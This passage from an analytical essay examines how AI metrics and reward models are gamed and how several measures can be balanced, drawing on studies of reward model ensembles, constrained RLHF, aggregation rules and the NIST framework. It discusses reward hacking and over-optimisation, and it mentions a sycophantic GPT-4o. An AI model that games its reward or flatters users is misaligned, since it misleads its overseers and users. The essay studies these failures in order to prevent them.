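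The theorem also describes the end point of optimisation, and the next product release may be far from that point. A system inside the Pareto frontier can still improve on one measure without getting worse on anything else.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell suggest two remedies. One is to make the optimiser leave the omitted attributes unchanged, so that any rise in the score is a real gain. This is hard when there are many such attributes and nobody has listed them. The other is to keep changing the score. At the start, the platform has little revenue and plenty of diversity, so rewarding revenue is sensible. Once all four attributes reach 5, the platform should stop or reward something else. Their guarantee for this second remedy assumes that the optimiser doesn't waste resources or change things faster than people can react. Changing the score also goes further than hiding or rotating test questions,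 because it changes which properties count.

Even a score that omits nothing can fail if it rewards a means as if it were an end. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) proves this with an example along the following lines. Reaching a goal earns 100 points but is followed by about 1,000 steps with no reward, so pursuing it earns about 0.1 points per step. If the score also mistakenly gives 5 points per step for waiting at an intermediate stage that has no value in itself, the optimiser does best by waiting there forever.

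### Rewards that draw effort away from other work

The people who build AI systems also respond to what their employer measures. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, modelled an employee who has several tasks, some easier to measure than others. Their motivating example was a dispute over paying teachers by their pupils' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, while opponents expected them to neglect curiosity, creative thinking and good writing, which the tests didn't cover.

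Suppose a safety team divides its week between improving a model's benchmark score and investigating strange behaviour that no benchmark covers. If the team's bonus depends on the benchmark, every hour of investigation costs it money. In the simplest version of the economic model, the team cares about how much it works in total but not about how it divides that work. Any bonus for only one task, however small, then leads the team to put all its effort into that task.

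Holmstrom and Milgrom showed that a fixed wage can be the best contract even when one task can be measured well, provided employees do some useful work without a bonus. More generally, the harder a task is to measure, the weaker the rewards should be for other tasks that compete for the same time. A good measure of that task makes it safer to reward the others, which is an argument for balancing several measures. If no good measure exists, weakening the rewards is better in their model than adding a bad measure.

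In the model, an employer also does better by giving the easily measured tasks to one person, with strong incentives, and the hard-to-measure ones to someone else. An AI company could let one team work on benchmark scores and pay another a fixed salary to look for failures.

Holmstrom and Milgrom support their theory with research on electronics companies, which tended to employ their own salespeople instead of independent agents when sales performance was hard to measure. The finding fits their model, but the setting is quite different from AI development.

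### Turning several scores into one verdict

When systems have several scores, which system is better depends on the aggregation rule, the method that turns the scores into one verdict. Suppose system X scores 95 for accuracy, 95 for safety and 35 for privacy, and system Y scores 74 on all three.

| Rule | System X | System Y | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 75 | 74 | X |
| Geometric mean (cube root of the product) | 68.1 | 74 | Y |
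| Minimum | 35 | 74 | Y |
| Floor of 60 on every score | Fails | Passes | Y |
| Strict priority, accuracy first | 95 | 74 | X |
| Strict priority, privacy first | 35 | 74 | Y |
| Pareto frontier | On it | On it | None |

A *weighted sum* multiplies each score by a weight for its importance and adds the results. If privacy has a weight of w and the other two share the rest, X scores 95 − 60w and Y scores 74. X wins if privacy's weight is below 35%. Equal weights put it at 33.3%, so a very small increase would make Y win. A developer can game a weighted sum by raising whichever score is easiest to raise and letting a harder one fall.

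Someone can also change a measure's scale. Suppose the privacy test starts reporting the average of the old score and 100, which keeps every system in the same order on privacy. X's privacy score becomes 67.5 and Y's becomes 87. X now wins even on the geometric mean, by 84.8 to 78.1, and it passes the floor of 60 unless the regulator moves the floor too. Rescaling can be innocent, as when aiXamine converts a correlation to a score from 0 to 100.

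The *geometric mean* gives the most credit for improving the lowest score. X could overtake Y by raising its privacy score from 35 to 45, whether by protecting privacy better or by training on the privacy test. The *minimum* counts only the lowest score. A system with scores of 95, 95 and 74 would only tie with Y, so its developer could let accuracy and safety each fall by 21 points without lowering the overall score.

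A *floor* stops a developer from making up for terrible privacy with excellent accuracy. But it gives developers no reason to exceed it, so a system that scores 60 on everything passes just as Y does. The bank that approved eight arbitrary applicants to reach an impact ratio of exactly 0.8 was responding to a floor.

Developers can also exploit noise in a test by repeating it until a system just below the floor passes. Suppose the floor for privacy is 60, a system's true score is 58, and the test has a standard deviation of 2 points. The system has a 16% chance of passing on one attempt and a 58% chance of passing at least once in five. If a regulator instead requires the lower end of the 95% confidence interval to reach 60, the system needs a measured score of about 64, and its chance of passing within five attempts falls to under 1%. However, a system with a true score of 62, which is above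 the floor, would then pass a single test only about 17% of the time.

*AI Deployment Authorisation* (Saparning, 2026) proposes a licensing scheme with rules of this kind. A system would need to reach a threshold on each of five scores: risk, alignment with human goals, effects on third parties, human control and ease of auditing. Where safety is critical, the lower end of each score's confidence interval would also have to reach the threshold. The scheme would allow weighted sums for low-risk administrative uses and strict priority for national security. It also requires specified kinds of evidence, such as real logs, before scoring begins, and Saparning argues that this will prevent gaming. Checking real logs would make it harder to falsify a score, but a developer could still train on the test or stop improving a system once it is just above a threshold. Nobody has yet tested the scheme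 on these points.

*Strict priority* compares systems on the most important score and looks at the next one only if there is a tie. Exact ties are rare, so the lower-ranked scores hardly ever matter. A developer could give up 50 points of privacy to gain a tenth of a point in safety. Treating small differences as ties avoids this but can produce a cycle in which every system loses to another. For example, if gaps under 3 points count as ties, and three systems score 90, 88 and 86 for safety and 50, 60 and 70 for accuracy, the second beats the first on accuracy and the third beats the second on accuracy, but the first beats the third on safety.

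*Reporting the whole frontier* means publishing every system that no other system beats on every measure, and leaving the choice to the buyer. This withholds the least information, but a developer can get its system onto the frontier by adding a measure on which that system scores best. If 20 systems had unrelated scores, about four would be on the frontier with two measures and about seven with three. With enough measures, nearly every developer could claim that its system was on the frontier.

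### Averaging several reward models

Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, tested whether averaging several reward models protects against over-optimisation. At each of three sizes, they trained five base models that differed only in random choices such as the sample of training text. They then turned each base model into five reward models for each of three tasks: summarising Reddit posts, being a helpful assistant, and writing summaries that stick to the facts.

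On ordinary data, all 25 reward models for a task were about equally accurate, but optimisation revealed differences between them. When reward models built from different base models were each used to pick the best of 16 drafts, their picks differed more than half the time on the first two tasks.

The researchers then combined reward models in groups of five. On the Reddit task, they compared the chosen summaries with those of the unoptimised model. Summaries chosen by a single reward model won 85.3% of the time on average. Those chosen by the average score of five reward models won 87.3% of the time when the five had the same base model, and 90% when they had different ones. Averaging helped more when the reward models had less in common. Taking the minimum of the five scores generally worked less well than other ways of combining them.

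The judge in this comparison was a larger reward model trained on the same human preferences as the smaller ones, so it could have shared some of their errors. Ratings from a separate language model, PaLM 2, also favoured the groups of five. But they showed more decline in quality during reinforcement learning, which suggests that the first judge's scores were too high.

Some flaws survived because all five reward models shared them. Lists appeared in about 8% of the assistant answers that people had judged, but in roughly half of the answers after training. Summaries of Reddit posts doubled in length and copied more of the original. Training for factual accuracy produced shorter summaries with fewer numbers, since summaries that say less contain fewer errors. Eisenstein and colleagues explain that optimisation moved the answers far from anything in the training data, where all the reward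 models made the same mistake.

An earlier study, *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023), had more encouraging results. It used an artificial "gold" reward model in place of people, as Gao and colleagues had, whereas Eisenstein and colleagues trained on real human preferences.

Theory now supports both findings. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves that averaging reward models reduces reward hacking if the individual models are unbiased. If they share a bias, the average still converges as more models are added, but it converges to the biased answer.

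A second measure adds little if it draws on the same source as the first, so it should come from a different one. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recommends checking a trained model with human judgements not used in training, along with adversarial prompts, safety tests and calibration checks. The sycophantic GPT-4o shows why this matters, since its training signal and OpenAI's trial with users both depended on users' approval.

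### Holding each measure at a target

Another approach is to raise each measure only as far as it remains informative. Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues (2023) tried this in *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF*, training GPT-2, a small and old language model, to continue everyday conversations. They rewarded it for using words similar to those in a reference reply and for having the same intent as that reply, such as asking a question. They judged true quality by averaging several other automatic measures of the text.

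When they optimised either reward alone, quality rose and then fell. They call the reward's value at the peak its *proxy point*. The two rewards were correlated, so the best combination of values differed from the two separate proxy points.

The usual method gives each reward a fixed weight. Moskovitz and colleagues instead set a target θ for each reward and let the weights change during training. Write v for the model's current value on a reward and μ for that reward's weight. Training then maximises

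closeness to the original model + μ₁(v₁ − θ₁) + μ₂(v₂ − θ₂)

Each reward's weight rises when the reward is below its target and falls when the reward is above it. In one version, weights can't go below zero, so the targets act as minimums. In another, weights can become negative, which pushes a reward back down if it exceeds its target.

Both versions produced better text than fixed weights did, even though the researchers had used ten preliminary runs to choose the weights and ten to find the targets. Targets 10% higher or lower gave worse results, as did targets that ignored the correlation between the rewards. The version that held rewards at their targets did slightly better than the one with floors, possibly because the floors let the intent reward keep rising past its proxy point.

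This complicates the complaint about developers who stop just above a floor. If a measure stops being informative above a certain value, developers are right to stop there, and a regulator who rewards higher scores may make things worse. Finding that value requires some data on true quality, as with the hacking threshold described earlier.

The study also covered only one small model, one task and two rewards, and no people judged the results. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) adapted the method to a single learned reward model for comparison, so it doesn't test whether balancing several measures works.

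### Diverse measures and unstable rankings

Balancing works best when measures have different weaknesses, but combining very different measures makes the overall ranking less stable. *Inherent Trade-Offs between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks* (Zhang and Hardt, 2024) treats a benchmark with many tasks as an election in which the tasks vote on the models. Some benchmarks average the scores, while others use only each task's ranking and count how often one model beats another.

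For rankings, they apply a famous theorem about voting by the economist Kenneth Arrow. With at least three tasks and three models, no method of combining rankings can always meet all of these conditions:

- No single task decides the result.
- If every task ranks one model above another, so does the overall ranking.
- The order of two models depends only on how the tasks rank those two.

Counting wins breaks the last condition, as one of their examples shows. Three models compete on nine tasks:

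| Tasks | Original ranking | Ranking after model D joins |
|---|---|---|
| 4 tasks | A, B, C | A, B, D, C |
| 3 tasks | B, C, A | B, D, C, A |
| 2 tasks | C, A, B | C, A, B, D |

At first, A and B each win 10 comparisons and C wins 7. After D is added, B has 19 wins, A has 16 and C has 9. B is now ahead of A, even though the order of A, B and C within each task has not changed.

This also suggests a way to game the ranking. D is worse than B on every task, but it beats A on three. The company that makes B could break the tie with A by submitting a second, worse version of its model.

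Averages have a different weakness. Replacing some of a task's correct answers with random ones moves every model's score on that task towards chance. The task still ranks the models the same way, but the gaps between their scores shrink, so the task has less influence on the average. Zhang and Hardt searched for the mix of such changes that would disturb each benchmark's overall ranking the most, and compared the result with the benchmark's diversity, which runs from 0 if all tasks rank the models identically to about 1 if the rankings are random.

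Among benchmarks that average scores, the more diverse ones had much less stable rankings. The correlation between diversity and the amount of reordering was 0.96. SuperGLUE, a set of similar language tasks, had a diversity of 0.13, and no model moved by more than 33% of the length of the ranking. OpenLLM, which mixes mathematics, science and common sense, had a diversity of 0.82, and one model moved by 86% of the length of the ranking. For benchmarks that count wins, the correlation between diversity and the reordering caused by adding models was 0.61.

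These are worst cases found by computer search, so ordinary noise would have a smaller effect. But someone trying to game a ranking would also search for the worst case, and a model could move by 45% even with at least half of each OpenLLM task left intact.

None of this is a problem for minimum absolute scores, since adding another system or giving a task less influence doesn't affect whether X reaches 60 for privacy. Instability is mainly a reason not to trust a single overall ranking much, as the changes in aiXamine's ranking under different weights also suggest.

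### Objections to balancing

More measures give a company more results to choose from, which makes fairness hacking easier. How much easier depends on how many of the tests a system must pass. In the earlier example, the unfair model was very likely to pass at least one of ten independent tests by luck, but its chance of passing all ten is only about one in ten million. Requiring a pass on every test therefore removes the benefit of picking the best result, provided that someone other than the company sets the list of tests. But this rule also makes it harder for good systems to pass. A system with a 95% chance of passing each test would pass all ten only about 60% of the time.

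Another worry is that many measures largely duplicate each other. *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (2026) analysed how 16 AI agent systems performed on a large collection of benchmarks. A single underlying factor accounted for 67.1% of the variation between benchmarks, so a buyer who adds another benchmark of this kind may learn little. The same factor accounted for only 32.0% at the level of individual tasks, so averaging hides some real differences. These benchmarks mostly test capability, and the figure for trust measures could be lower. Measures that agree today can also stop agreeing once somebody optimises one of them, as the reward models in Eisenstein and colleagues' study did. A redundant measure can then help reveal gaming, as long as nobody optimises it too.

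Critics also object that weights hide value judgements. In the example of X and Y, giving privacy a weight of 33% makes X the better system, but a reader who sees only "75 to 74" wouldn't know that the result depends on that choice. But using a single measure is also a value judgement, since it gives every other property a weight of zero. Publishing the weights and the separate scores lets others see these judgements and disagree with them.

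Publication doesn't help if the people choosing the weights want incompatible things. Manheim warns that a measure chosen as a compromise between conflicting goals may not track any of them, and that using it can be worse than doing nothing. He suggests structured discussion to reach goals that everyone can accept, even if nobody considers them ideal. He also recommends "pre-gaming", in which designers imagine, before adopting a measure, how people would game it. For a set of measures, they could try to describe a system that would pass every test but that nobody should use.

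The hardest objection to answer is that some properties will remain unmeasured. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem applies to twenty measures as much as to one if the list omits something that matters and can get very bad. Designers can revise the list, weaken the rewards and let experienced testers block a release for reasons no score captures. These steps reduce the pressure on the omitted properties or make the damage easier to see, but each depends on people noticing a problem in time.

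### What NIST asks about trade-offs

In its voluntary framework for managing AI risks, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) asks developers to balance trust properties according to how they will use a system. *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), an excerpt from the framework, lists seven groups of these properties, covering validity, safety, security, accountability, explainability, privacy and fairness. It warns that working on them one at a time won't make a system trustworthy, because they affect each other. For example, methods that protect privacy can reduce accuracy when data is scarce, which can affect decisions about fairness.

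The framework doesn't specify how to combine the measures. It describes trustworthiness as "only as strong as its weakest characteristics", which suggests using the lowest score, and it treats validity and reliability as a necessary condition, which suggests a required threshold for those two. But it also states that not every characteristic matters in every setting and calls for developers to balance them, which leaves room for weighting. People still have to choose the measures and thresholds.

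According to NIST, analysis can show that a trade-off exists and how large it is, but not how to resolve it. That choice depends on the values at stake, and the developer should make it openly and be able to justify it. Inside Tech Media's summary of the NIST framework describes measurement as a "traceable basis" for such decisions. Someone can later check what the developer knew when it accepted a low score.

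When the framework came out, NIST's *AI RMF Roadmap* (2023) listed more specific guidance on trade-offs as work still to be done. By July 2026, NIST was revising the framework. Researchers haven't supplied that guidance either. McCormack and Bendechache (2024), in *Ethical AI Governance*, reviewed methods for scoring trustworthy AI and found inconsistent criteria even among similar methods in similar industries. They called for benchmarks and acceptable thresholds for each use, and concluded that a person still has to decide what counts as fair in a given case.

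A developer could therefore choose either X or Y and still follow the framework. If it chose X for a hospital, it would have to explain why a privacy score of 35 was acceptable there. The same score might be easier to defend in a system that never handles personal data.
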